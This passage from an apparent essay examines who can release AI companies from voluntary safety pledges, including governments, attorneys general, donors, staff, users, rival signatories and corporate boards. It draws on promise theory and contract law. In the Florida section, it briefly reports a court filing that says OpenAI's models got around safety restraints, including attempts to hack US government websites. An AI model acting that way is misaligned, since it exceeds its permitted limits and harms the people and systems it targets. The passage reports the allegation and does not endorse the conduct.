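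A majority vote would solve that problem only if something gives the vote authority. If Maya made her promise to a residents' association that makes decisions by voting, Asha and Carmen can outvote Bill. If she made a separate promise to each of the three, they can't, just as two of her creditors couldn't vote to cancel her debt to a third. Similarly, if most people in an opinion poll say they don't mind a company dropping its pledge, that may be good evidence of what people want, but the minority never agreed to let the poll decide for them.

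The neighbours could also ask Carmen to speak for them. Her consent would then release Maya if they had given her power over this question and not just asked her to pass on messages. Someone who can't choose may need a representative whom they didn't appoint. Sreenivasan says that people who decide for unconscious patients can hold in trust the power to waive a duty. The right remains the patient's, and the representative has the power only because that serves the patient's interests. It therefore matters why a representative has control. Similarly, Sreenivasan says that individuals have rights under the criminal law if public prosecutors control cases because that is best for individual members of the public, but not if the reason is to keep the administration of justice consistent.

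It is hard to see how the promisor could act as the promisee's representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Albrecht for an exception. Parents who promise a young child a good education can accept the promise on the child's behalf, because they are already responsible for the child. A company has no such responsibility for the adults who read its website. Accepting a promise for a child is also much easier to defend than cancelling it for her.

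### If nobody accepted the pledge

A company might reply that it has no promisees to consult, because it published the pledge on a website, most people never read it, and nobody asked the few who did whether they accepted it. If a promise needs someone to accept it, then perhaps the pledge was closer to a vow, a solemn commitment that need not be made to anyone.

The company is partly right. De Kenessey says that a promise misfires if the person it is addressed to never hears it. On his account, and on Gilbert's and Scanlon's, no company can have made a promise to every person on earth, regardless of how its press release was worded.

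For people who did hear the pledge, though, the objection is weaker. De Kenessey asks only that they recognise the promise and don't object. Shiffrin doubts that acceptance is necessary. People have an interest in avoiding the sometimes awkward relation between promisor and promisee, but she thinks an easy opportunity to refuse or waive the promise protects them well enough. A pledge to test models before releasing them hardly puts its readers in an awkward position, and anyone who dislikes it can write to the company and say so.

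Acceptance may also come later than the promise. Hallie Liberto, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points to cases where the promisee is absent or not yet known. If a college promises a scholarship to whoever comes top in next summer's exam, it seems to have an obligation before anyone sits the exam. A company could perhaps owe its pledge in the same way to people who become customers next year. But this argument might not cover someone who never learns of the pledge.

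Even if the pledge was a vow, the company may not be free to drop it. It would need something like Thomas Hobbes's argument that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Several philosophers who write about vows and oaths reject that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alida Liberman treats vows and oaths as resolutions without exceptions, and argues that some commitments of this kind can't be revoked. Kyle Fruh thinks an oath is a distinct kind of obligation, owed to nobody. If a doctor's oath is like that, no patient can release her from it, and she can't release herself by growing tired of it. A company that called its pledge a vow would lose the people who might have released it, and would still have to show that it could release itself.

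The theories disagree about who has a claim. Suppose a woman reads a company's pledge and thinks it is sincere, but doubts that the company will keep it. Shiffrin can count her as a promisee, but Principle F doesn't cover her. Her brother has never heard of the pledge, though the company's model could harm him. Hart would say he has no right under the promise, while an interest theorist might say he has one. Someone judging a withdrawal can avoid much of this dispute by looking first for people who qualify on all four accounts because they asked the company for an assurance, heard it, believed it and said they welcomed it. If any such people haven't agreed to the withdrawal, nobody has released the company from its promise to them, whatever it owes to everyone else.

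## Whether a government that brokered a pledge can release a company

Government officials are the people most likely to have asked an AI company for a safety promise. In each of the three main brokered pledges, officials asked for an assurance, received it and announced it with approval. Companies would find it convenient if the same officials could release them, because a company can ring a government department but not the public. But a government that obtains a pledge may have no more power to release the company than a neighbour who talked Maya into the drive would have to release her.

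### The three brokered pledges

President Biden's White House announced the first pledge on July 21, 2023, with seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledge contains eight commitments, including testing models, publishing reports on them, guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound.

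Companies that joined later made a slightly different promise. The July commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, including GPT-4. For later signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, because under the July wording those commitments wouldn't have applied to a firm behind OpenAI until it overtook OpenAI. The companies expected the commitments to last until similar regulations were in place, and neither text mentions a regulator, a penalty or anyone who could release a company sooner.

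The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, and four more did later. They included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and the large American developers. The companies promised to assess their most advanced models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and hold back models above their own risk thresholds. These commitments are voluntary too, with no penalty and no procedure for leaving. The text gives governments a role, but not specifically the two hosts. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their "home governments" where appropriate, and should share with such parties details that are too sensitive to publish.

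President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the newest of the three on September 29, 2026. Later reports list SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, while Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Besides the four layers of controls and audits, the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The wording that Webindia123 and Free Press Journal reproduce includes no end date, means of withdrawing or penalty. The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally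 binding' safety commitments*.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the president's AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that companies "must" hold this meeting, but if Stan's wording is right, a company that tries and fails to hold it has not broken a promise. No deadline has been set for finishing the audits, so a company could hire its auditor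 on time and let the audit run for years.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the Accord "nonbinding". Semafor presumably meant that no court would enforce it, which is compatible with Trump's description of it as "morally binding".

### Four parts a government can play

Suppose that Tom's neighbour Ruth had a hand in arranging the lift. What she can release depends on the part she played.

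Someone who brokers a promise may also be the promisee. If it was Ruth's turn to collect Tom's father and Maya promised Ruth that she would go instead, Maya owes the drive to Ruth, who can release her by saying she would rather go herself. A government is in Ruth's position when a company promises it something the government wants for its own purposes, such as early warning of a model that could help attackers break into government computers. The government can then release the company, even if that is a foolish decision.

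Ruth may be Tom's agent, someone who acts for him with authority he has given her. If Tom asked her to find a driver, Maya owes the drive to Tom, even though she has only spoken to Ruth. Permission to arrange a lift doesn't obviously include permission to cancel one, so if Ruth says the drive is off, Maya should check with Tom. Similarly, a government that obtained a pledge for the public might be able to release the company on the public's behalf, but only if its authority includes doing so.

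Or perhaps Ruth just happened to be in the kitchen when Maya made her promise. As a witness, she can confirm what Maya said and tell her off if she doesn't turn up, but she can't release Maya from the promise, because Maya didn't make it to her. A government would be a witness if it only gave the companies a platform and issued a press release.

Ruth could also be a party to a wider arrangement, in which Maya drives, Ruth cooks supper and Tom pays for the petrol and the food. If Ruth says she doesn't mind whether Maya drives, she gives up her own claim but not Tom's. A government that joined a pledge in this way could release a company from what it owed the government, but every other party would have to decide for itself.

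Many people will think that an elected government acts for the public. The public can't meet to consider a company's request to be released, and officials already act on its behalf when they sign treaties and settle lawsuits. A legislature can repeal a legal safety requirement, so it may seem odd that a government couldn't excuse a company from a voluntary promise.

A government can decide what its courts will enforce, but that doesn't let it give up what other people are owed. If someone owes you £50, for example, the government can't waive the debt on your behalf. It would likewise need authority from the public to release a company from a promise made to them. Winning an election is a rather weak basis for claiming that authority, and no basis for claiming it on behalf of people abroad who use the same models but had no vote.

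An agent also has to act for the person it represents, and a release is suspect if the agent has its own reasons for granting it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. OpenAI's president, who signed the Accord, and his wife gave $25 million. The donations don't show that anyone has bought a release, and there is no sign that a company has asked for one. But a government with such supporters would need to give the public good reasons before releasing a company on its behalf. A release would also seem to go against what many voters want, since 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in the same report worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

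### Which part fits which pledge

A government can play several of these parts in a single document. The table compares how well each one fits.

| The government's part | What it can release | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promisee | Whatever the company owes the government | Fits the commitments on sharing information and, less clearly, security | Fits home governments better than the hosts | Fits well, especially for the December deadlines |
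| Agent for the public | The public's claims, if the public gave it that authority | Some support, but no sign of authority to cancel | Weak, since many of the people affected live elsewhere | Some support, but no sign of authority to cancel |
| Witness | Nothing | Fits most of the list | Fits the two hosts best | Weak, since officials negotiated deadlines |
| Fellow party | Its own claim only | Weak, since the government undertook nothing | Weak, for the same reason | Fits the president's signature, though he undertook nothing |

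A government could release a company from some of the commitments on the 2023 list but not others. The companies promised to work toward sharing information about risks with governments, including the US government, and to "engage closely" with them. If a department told a company that it had no use for some of this information, the company could reasonably stop sending it. The same department couldn't excuse the company from marking AI-generated pictures, because the stated purpose of that commitment is to let people tell when a picture is AI-generated, and they would still need the marks even if the department didn't care about them.

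On Scanlon's account, whether someone is a promisee depends on whether they wanted an assurance and got it. The officials who obtained the list presumably wanted all of it, so the government may be a promisee of every commitment. But if users also heard the assurance and wanted it, they have claims of their own that the government can't waive, as Asha and Carmen did when Bill told Maya to carry on drumming.

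The Seoul text gives the two hosts, Britain and South Korea, very little that they could waive. They convened the summit and announced the result, but the text gives a continuing role to the companies' home governments, and only a few of the signatories are British or South Korean. OpenAI, for example, is to seek input "as appropriate" from the US government, not the British one. Even a home government only advises on thresholds and receives information, so a company that consults it hasn't given it the power to abolish a threshold.

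Suppose, however, that the hosts are promisees and the UK alone tells a company that it may deploy a model above its threshold. The company still owes South Korea the same restraint, unless South Korea has agreed to let the UK decide. This is true whether the company made one promise to both hosts or a separate promise to each. The two hosts together could release the company only if nobody else had a claim, which seems unlikely because companies made the pledge at a global summit and published it.

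The Accord is the best candidate for a pledge that a government could release a company from, because the president signed it and told reporters he did so "as president." That could make him a party to it, but it is hard to find anything in the text that he committed to do. Its commitments fall on the companies, not on the United States. People can sign a document without becoming parties to it. A registrar, for example, signs the marriage register without becoming a party to the marriage or gaining the power to dissolve it.

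The document's two names also suggest different answers. An accord is normally an agreement between its signatories, which would make the government the companies' counterparty. A joint commitment sounds like a promise the companies made together and owe to someone else, perhaps customers and the public, since the text refers to giving them confidence in the technology. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the document as a path towards self-regulation. If that is right, officials may be little more than influential observers.

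Officials' later actions make that harder to accept. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In December it agreed dates with them. Promisees demand performance and negotiate timetables. Regulators do too, but the administration had chosen not to regulate. It therefore seems fair to treat the government as one of the Accord's promisees, though probably not the only one.

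The task force's power to release a company is clearest for deadlines. The companies agreed with the task force to hire auditors by December 31, so a company that needs until February would naturally ask the task force. Customers who saw the published date might feel let down, but they seem to have little basis for insisting on December if the task force agreed to February. The company would still have to hire an auditor. It had already committed to outside assessment in September, in a statement that referred to the confidence of customers and the public, and the task force can't give up their claims by changing its own timetable.

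### When a new government takes office

A government, like a company, outlasts the people who run it. If the United States was a promisee of the 2023 commitments, its claim passed to the next administration on inauguration day, and Biden's former officials can no longer release the companies. Any claims held by the two hosts of the Seoul summit have also passed to new leaders, since British voters changed their government about six weeks after the summit and South Korea elected a new president in June 2025. Trump's remark that he signed the Accord "as president" suggests that his successor will inherit whatever claim he acquired.

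So the Trump administration could have released the companies from whatever they owed the government under the 2023 pledge. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI, on January 20, 2025, didn't mention the pledge, though some people assume it released the companies. Biden had issued that order in October 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments. It directed federal agencies and led to a legal requirement for developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days after revoking it, Trump told officials to review actions the government had taken under the order, which didn't include the companies' July promises.

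It is worth keeping apart three things that a new government might do:

1. It might say nothing about the pledge. Tom may not mention the lift all week, and Maya still owes it.
2. It might rescind some other instrument. Tom had asked his younger brother to make up the spare bed for their father, and now tells him not to bother. Maya may wonder whether the father is coming home at all, and she would do well to ask. But Tom has released his brother, not her.
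3. It might expressly release the company, as Tom would if he told Maya that she needn't drive.

When a government has been asked for something or has noticed a failure, its silence is easy to misread as a release. If December 31 passes and one of the six companies has no auditor, the White House may say nothing to avoid embarrassing it. That silence wouldn't be the agreement that de Kenessey requires when a promisor wants to be let off. A decision not to prosecute is similar. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the two officials chosen to head the task force. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. If it decided not to sue a company that had dropped a pledge, it would be making a choice about its own caseload, and the company would still owe what it owed before.

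A company could object that people can also release each other from promises by conduct. If Maya has promised to drive Tom to the hospital and he, knowing she is ready, drives himself without telling her, she can stop waiting. Similarly, the new administration had made clear that it disliked Biden's AI policy, so a company might reasonably have concluded that it no longer wanted the pledges.

This argument is weaker because the pledges and the order were different kinds of thing. The administration objected to government control of AI development, and a government might prefer voluntary commitments to such control, as this one later said it did. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the Accord the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that inferred in January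 2025 that Washington had no further interest in voluntary promises would have been wrong, and it could have asked the administration.

The Accord didn't release the companies from the 2023 pledge either. Five of its six signatories, all except xAI, had made the earlier commitments, and both documents cover outside testing and security. But a new promise replaces an old one only if the people concerned mean it to. If Maya promises in October to drive Tom's father to the dentist, she hasn't cancelled her promise to bring him home from hospital. The reported text of the Accord doesn't mention the earlier pledge, and it contains nothing about marking AI-generated images or publishing a report on each major model.

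An official with authority over the matter could expressly release the companies by simply writing that the United States no longer asks them to keep the July 2023 commitments, or could excuse a named company from a particular commitment. The official's authority matters more than the format. The White House published the December deadlines through an account on X, so a release might well appear there too. A post by an adviser calling the old commitments a mistake would not release anyone, because it would only express an opinion. Even an authorised release would cover only what the companies owed the government, and it should say so, if only to stop a company from presenting it as the whole country's permission.

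### What contract law says about beneficiaries

Courts face a similar problem when two parties make a contract to benefit someone else and later want to change it. The pledges probably aren't contracts, so the rules for those cases are only an analogy, but they are useful because judges and scholars have thought hard about when the original parties lose the power to change the contract.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) separates intended beneficiaries, who can enforce a promise, from incidental ones, who can't. Under section 302, a person is an intended beneficiary if giving them a right to performance fits the parties' intention and the performance would either pay off a debt the promisee owes them or give them a benefit the promisee means them to have. If the drive were a contract, Tom's father would be an intended beneficiary, and the café beside the hospital, which would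 have sold Maya a coffee, would be an incidental one.

Under Section 311, the promisor and the promisee can agree to change or cancel a duty that would benefit someone else, unless the contract rules this out. They lose that power once the beneficiary, before hearing of the change, materially changes position in justified reliance on the promise, sues to enforce it, or agrees to the promise at the request of one of the parties. So Tom and Maya could call off the drive on Wednesday, but if Tom's father had already turned down a place in the hospital's own car because he was expecting Maya, they would need his agreement. This differs from Hart's view, which leaves control with the son. A 1999 English statute has a broadly similar rule to Section 311.

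Section 311 would allow a government and a company to cancel a brokered pledge for a while, provided that the government was the promisee. They might lose the power to cancel the company's duty to a hospital that had chosen its model because of the testing pledge, if the hospital was an intended beneficiary and its reliance was justified. Someone who had merely read about the pledge and approved would not limit their power to cancel, because approval counts only if the government or the company asked for it, and publishing a list on a website is not obviously a request for agreement.

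Most members of the public would have trouble enforcing such a pledge in court. Under section 313, a company that contracts with a government to do something for the public is generally not liable to individual members of the public for the losses that follow if it fails. There are exceptions, such as when the contract provides for that liability. Without this rule, a company that agrees to supply a city with water might owe damages to every household and business in it, far beyond anything it agreed to or charged for.

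In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), the Supreme Court of California applied similar reasoning to people with a much more specific interest. Three companies had contracted with the federal government to hire and train unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. Residents who qualified for the jobs sued, alleging that the companies had provided far fewer than they promised. The court ruled four to three that the residents were only incidental beneficiaries, because the government had meant to help the neighbourhood as a whole and the contracts dealt with failure by having the companies refund money to the government. The dissenting judges thought that the residents were exactly the people the programme existed to help. Someone who reads about a pledge in a White House press release would have a weaker claim than those residents, and is unlikely to succeed.

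The US Supreme Court's decision in *Astra v. Santa Clara County* (2011) is a weaker guide to voluntary pledges. Drug manufacturers had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that limited what they could charge certain clinics and hospitals. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these facilities, sued the companies for overcharging. The court unanimously held that the county couldn't sue. The agreements only repeated what a statute already required, and Congress had left enforcement to the department. The county had no right to sue under the statute, and letting it sue under the agreements would have bypassed that limit. This reasoning doesn't fit the 2023, Seoul and 2026 pledges well, because they went beyond what the law required at the time. It will fit much better if Congress turns the Accord's four layers into law, as the signatories said it might, and companies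 then sign standard forms promising to comply.

These rules determine who can sue a company, but it can also owe something to people who have no right to sue. Judges limit claims partly because the damages could be ruinous. That is a good reason to keep a million people from suing over one broken promise, but a much weaker reason to deny them an explanation. The residents' defeat in *Martinez* did not mean that the companies had kept their word.

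Section 311 also assumes that we know who the promisee is, which the brokered pledges leave unclear. A government and a company could settle that by stating in the pledge who may change it. They could write, for example, that the secretary of commerce may excuse a company from a commitment after publishing the reasons and hearing objections for sixty days. Readers would then know about that condition from the start, and a company that wanted to be released would know whom to ask.

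## Whether the public, users, staff or rival signatories can release a company

AI companies' pledges so far rarely name anyone who may release the company. A company that wants a release therefore has to work out whom it made the promise to and ask them. Apart from governments, they might be the public, the company's users, its staff, its investors and donors, or the rivals that signed the same pledge. Someone judging a withdrawal can ask whether the company addressed the pledge to these people, whether they relied on it, and whether they could do anything that would count as a release. Most of them can give up their own claim, but hardly any can do so on behalf of others.

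### Who could speak for the public

Companies have the public in mind when they make safety pledges. Zuckerberg, for example, mentioned the American people when he explained the Accord. Some members of the public have probably relied on the pledges, such as a campaigner who stopped pressing for a law because companies had promised to do what it would have required. But the public as a whole cannot answer a company that asks to be released, so somebody would have to answer on its behalf.

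A legislature has the best general claim to do this. Voters choose its members, who debate in the open and record their votes, and people on the losing side mostly accept the result. But an ordinary law does not release a company from its promise. Suppose a company has promised a safety report on every major model, and a legislature then requires one report a year. The law sets a minimum, so the company can obey it and still keep its promise. To release the company, the legislature would have to say that it was doing so, and it would be speaking only for its own country. Anyone who had personally relied on the promise might also object that the vote gave away something that belonged to them.

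A company could instead consult the public. If it publishes a proposed change and invites comments, it may learn that the change is a bad idea, but the people who reply have no authority over the claims of those who don't. A citizens' panel is better in one respect, because its verdict is some evidence of what the public would think if it had time to study the question. Organisers could, for example, draw a hundred people by lot and give them a fortnight with experts who disagree. But being chosen by lot doesn't give the members authority over other people's claims, and the company might have picked the experts and paid for the panel's accommodation.

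Either method would work much better if the company wrote it into the pledge. For example, the company could promise to keep a safeguard unless a panel chosen by an independent body agreed to drop it. Readers would then know from the start what the company was offering.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Charity law has long dealt with this problem, because the people a charity exists to help often can't speak for themselves. If a donor leaves money for research into a rare disease, many of the patients who will benefit aren't ill yet. American states therefore let the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, go to court on their behalf.

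OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice, which serves a state of about a million people, says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

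OpenAI's founders made several promises, or something close to promises. A federal judge's January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes founding documents that said the technology would benefit the public. They also said OpenAI would "seek to open source" the technology (publish it for others to use and build on) and would not be "organized for the private gain of any person".

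In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, working with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. After they pressed the company, it proposed instead that the business become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that largely overlapped:

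- The nonprofit keeps control of the new company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
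- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off the company's board.

Delaware also required advance notice of significant changes in governance. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

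These agreements don't release OpenAI from its founding promises. Each attorney general agreed only not to oppose one transaction. California's agreement depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate information, and in it the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Neither document mentions open source, so OpenAI still owed the public whatever it had owed on that subject before the restructuring. Similarly, if Maya had promised Tom that she would bring his father home in her car, and Tom agreed that she could use a taxi as long as she rode along, she would still have to get his father home.

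In practice, though, the public lost its main chance of stopping the restructuring when the two attorneys general agreed not to block it, because they were the officials best placed to do so on the public's behalf. Someone who thinks the founders promised that private investors would never get rich from the technology could fairly say that the two officials let that promise lapse.

They also obtained new promises, and California's are unusually clear about who can release OpenAI. The company made them to the attorney general, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only with both sides' written consent. The promise of nonprofit control is weaker, because it lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of stock, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give that stock up. The attorney general would presumably get 21 days' notice, as for any change of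 control, but the agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

Other companies can't easily copy this arrangement. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not charities, so no attorney general represents the readers of their safety policies as Jennings represents OpenAI's beneficiaries. Even at OpenAI, the attorney general's power covers the charity's mission and assets, but not every pledge the company has signed. Neither official claimed to excuse OpenAI from its Seoul summit promises.

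### Florida's request to a court

An attorney general can also act for the public as consumers, even if the company is not a charity. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

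On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors while the case continues, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. The motion lists times when OpenAI's models got around safety restraints, including attempts to hack US government websites, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. Uthmeier said that if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down", he could join the request. OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

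Florida is suing OpenAI under a statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so it can argue that the company misled people about how safe the product was without having to show that the company made anyone a promise. A safety pledge could be evidence in such a case, but the state would be enforcing its own law rather than the pledge.

The power to enforce a law on people's behalf also doesn't include the power to release a company from its promises to them. If Uthmeier settled the case, that would end the claims Florida had brought. A user in Tampa who had relied on one of OpenAI's pledges would still have whatever moral claim she had, and Uthmeier never represented users in Ohio.

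### What donors, investors and staff were told

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding promises as a donor. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017, as the founders discussed a for-profit arm, he told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, also sent word that he wanted to continue with the non-profit. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they changed course three months later "then it was a lie".

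Altman's reply describes a feeling and, read alone, contains no promise. But he was answering a demand for a firm commitment, much as the bank's officers were answering a direct question from the Currys. Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million but kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI on claims including fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use a gift for its intended charitable purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), said that a donor without a binding contract can't control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her view that whether a charitable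 trust existed "remains a toss-up".

In January 2026 the judge let the case go to trial, rejecting OpenAI's argument that a donor has no standing, or right to bring such a case. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed others with a special interest in the trust to do so, and her order, reproduced by FindLaw, treats Musk as one of them. It relies partly on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law, which says that donors' reasonable expectations deserve respect. Musk still had to prove his claim that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay open source and nonprofit.

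The trial didn't settle that. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that nobody promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. The jury didn't decide whether that was true, because it answered only the questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

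The case gives some support to the idea that a donor can enforce the conditions of a gift, though it rests on one trial judge's ruling, and a donor who waits too long can lose the chance to enforce them. It gives less support to the idea that a donor can release a charity from those conditions. Altman sent Musk a draft outline of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and Musk replied to neither. If Musk had replied with his approval, he would have given up his own complaint. The attorney general could still have objected, because the judge held that a donor's right to sue adds to the attorney general's power rather than replacing it.

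Investors are in a different position because companies usually tell them that safety may cost them money. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, it announced that investors would get a "capped return" and that the mission would come ahead of it. Such a statement is closer to a warning to investors than a promise. They can't release the company from putting safety first, because the point was to protect other people from pressure to earn more for investors. But an investor can waive an assurance that she asked for on her own account. If a fund invested only after the company promised it that outsiders would test every model, the fund has a claim that it can waive.

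Staff often have a better claim than investors. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because a recruiter tells her that the company has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind. The company has given her an assurance directly, and she has relied on it. She can release the company from what it owes her if she understands what is changing and tells the company she agrees. Staying after the company drops the pledge isn't enough to release it, because she may have a mortgage or think she can do more good from the inside. A colleague who joins after reading the new policy has no such claim.

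A staff vote for the change would be useful evidence that the people closest to the technology think it sensible. But it couldn't waive the claims of employees who voted against it or have since left. Employees who vote on what the company should do are also helping the promisor decide, so outsiders would have no more reason to feel bound by the result than by a board vote.

### Users and new terms of service

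Companies ask their users for consent more often than they ask anyone else, because they ask users to accept each new version of the terms of service. A company might argue that millions of users have agreed to a change in its pledge by accepting the terms since then.

What users agreed to depends on the terms. A user who accepts new terms about billing and data storage hasn't agreed to anything about outside testing. Accepting may release the company from what it owed that user if the terms state prominently that the company no longer promises outside testing and that the user gives up any claim based on the old promise. That is harder to argue if the notice was on page nineteen or the user had no real choice. A clinic that has built its appointment system on a model, for example, can't move to another one overnight and may accept the terms simply to stay open.

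Even a well-informed user who is free to leave can release the company only from her own claim. If the company promised not to launch an untested model, it would still be bound by that promise to any user who cancelled her account rather than agree, and to any promisee who never had an account.

### Companies that signed together

Companies that sign the same pledge may have claims on each other, since each may have signed only because the others did. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. Each gains 3 if both test. A firm that skips the tests gains 2 whatever the other does, and a firm that tests while the other skips gains nothing. If a firm thinks the other will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* to it on average and skipping is worth 2, so it should test only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

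Both firms would rather that both tested, but neither wants to test without good reason to trust the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the firms promise each other that they will test, each has more reason to expect that the other will. A firm that then tests because it trusted its rival's signature has relied on an assurance that it wanted and that the rival meant to give. Scanlon's account requires roughly this of a promisee.

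The real competition may be harsher than this. If a firm would gain 4 by skipping the tests while its rival carried them out, it would do better to skip them whether or not its rival tested. Trust alone would then not be enough, and a promise would work only if the firm cared about keeping its word or expected to suffer for breaking it.

It is unclear how far the existing pledges were mutual. Companies signed the 2023 White House list in three batches over a year, so the first seven can't have relied on Apple's later signature, though Apple may have relied on theirs. The 2026 Accord looks more like a mutual promise, since six companies made it together, spoke of what "each of our companies" would do, and agreed to keep meeting to update their standards. This doesn't prove that any of these companies would have refused to sign alone.

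If the signatories also made their promises to one another, each can release the others from the promise to test that they made to it. If they all do so, they no longer owe one another testing, but they still owe it to the public. Similarly, if Maya and the trombonist downstairs each agreed to stop playing at ten partly because the other did, they can release each other, but not from the promise they also made to Asha, Bill and Carmen, who are trying to sleep. A release agreed among rivals deserves particular suspicion, because each company gives up its claim on the others in return for being spared the burden of testing. Whether one company's breach entitles the others to withdraw is a separate question, since a company that breaks its promise hasn't thereby agreed to release the others from theirs.

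### A company's own board or trust

A company that changes a pledge can most easily point to approval from one of its own bodies. Anthropic has an unusual one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Their role is to help keep the company to its public mission, so they can seem to represent the public.

But the public didn't appoint them and can't replace them, and their powers come from Anthropic's own corporate arrangements. They can approve the end of a pledge but can't release the company from it, just as Maya's husband can advise her about Friday but can't excuse her on Tom's behalf. The Trust could release the company only if the people the company made the promise to had given it that authority, or if the original pledge had said that the company would keep a safeguard unless the Trust agreed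 to drop it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a little closer to an outside body, because two attorneys general insisted on its powers and California must be notified in advance of any material change to them. But those officials stressed the committee's power to be stricter than OpenAI's own thresholds. Neither agreement explicitly allows the committee to release the company from a promise to someone else.

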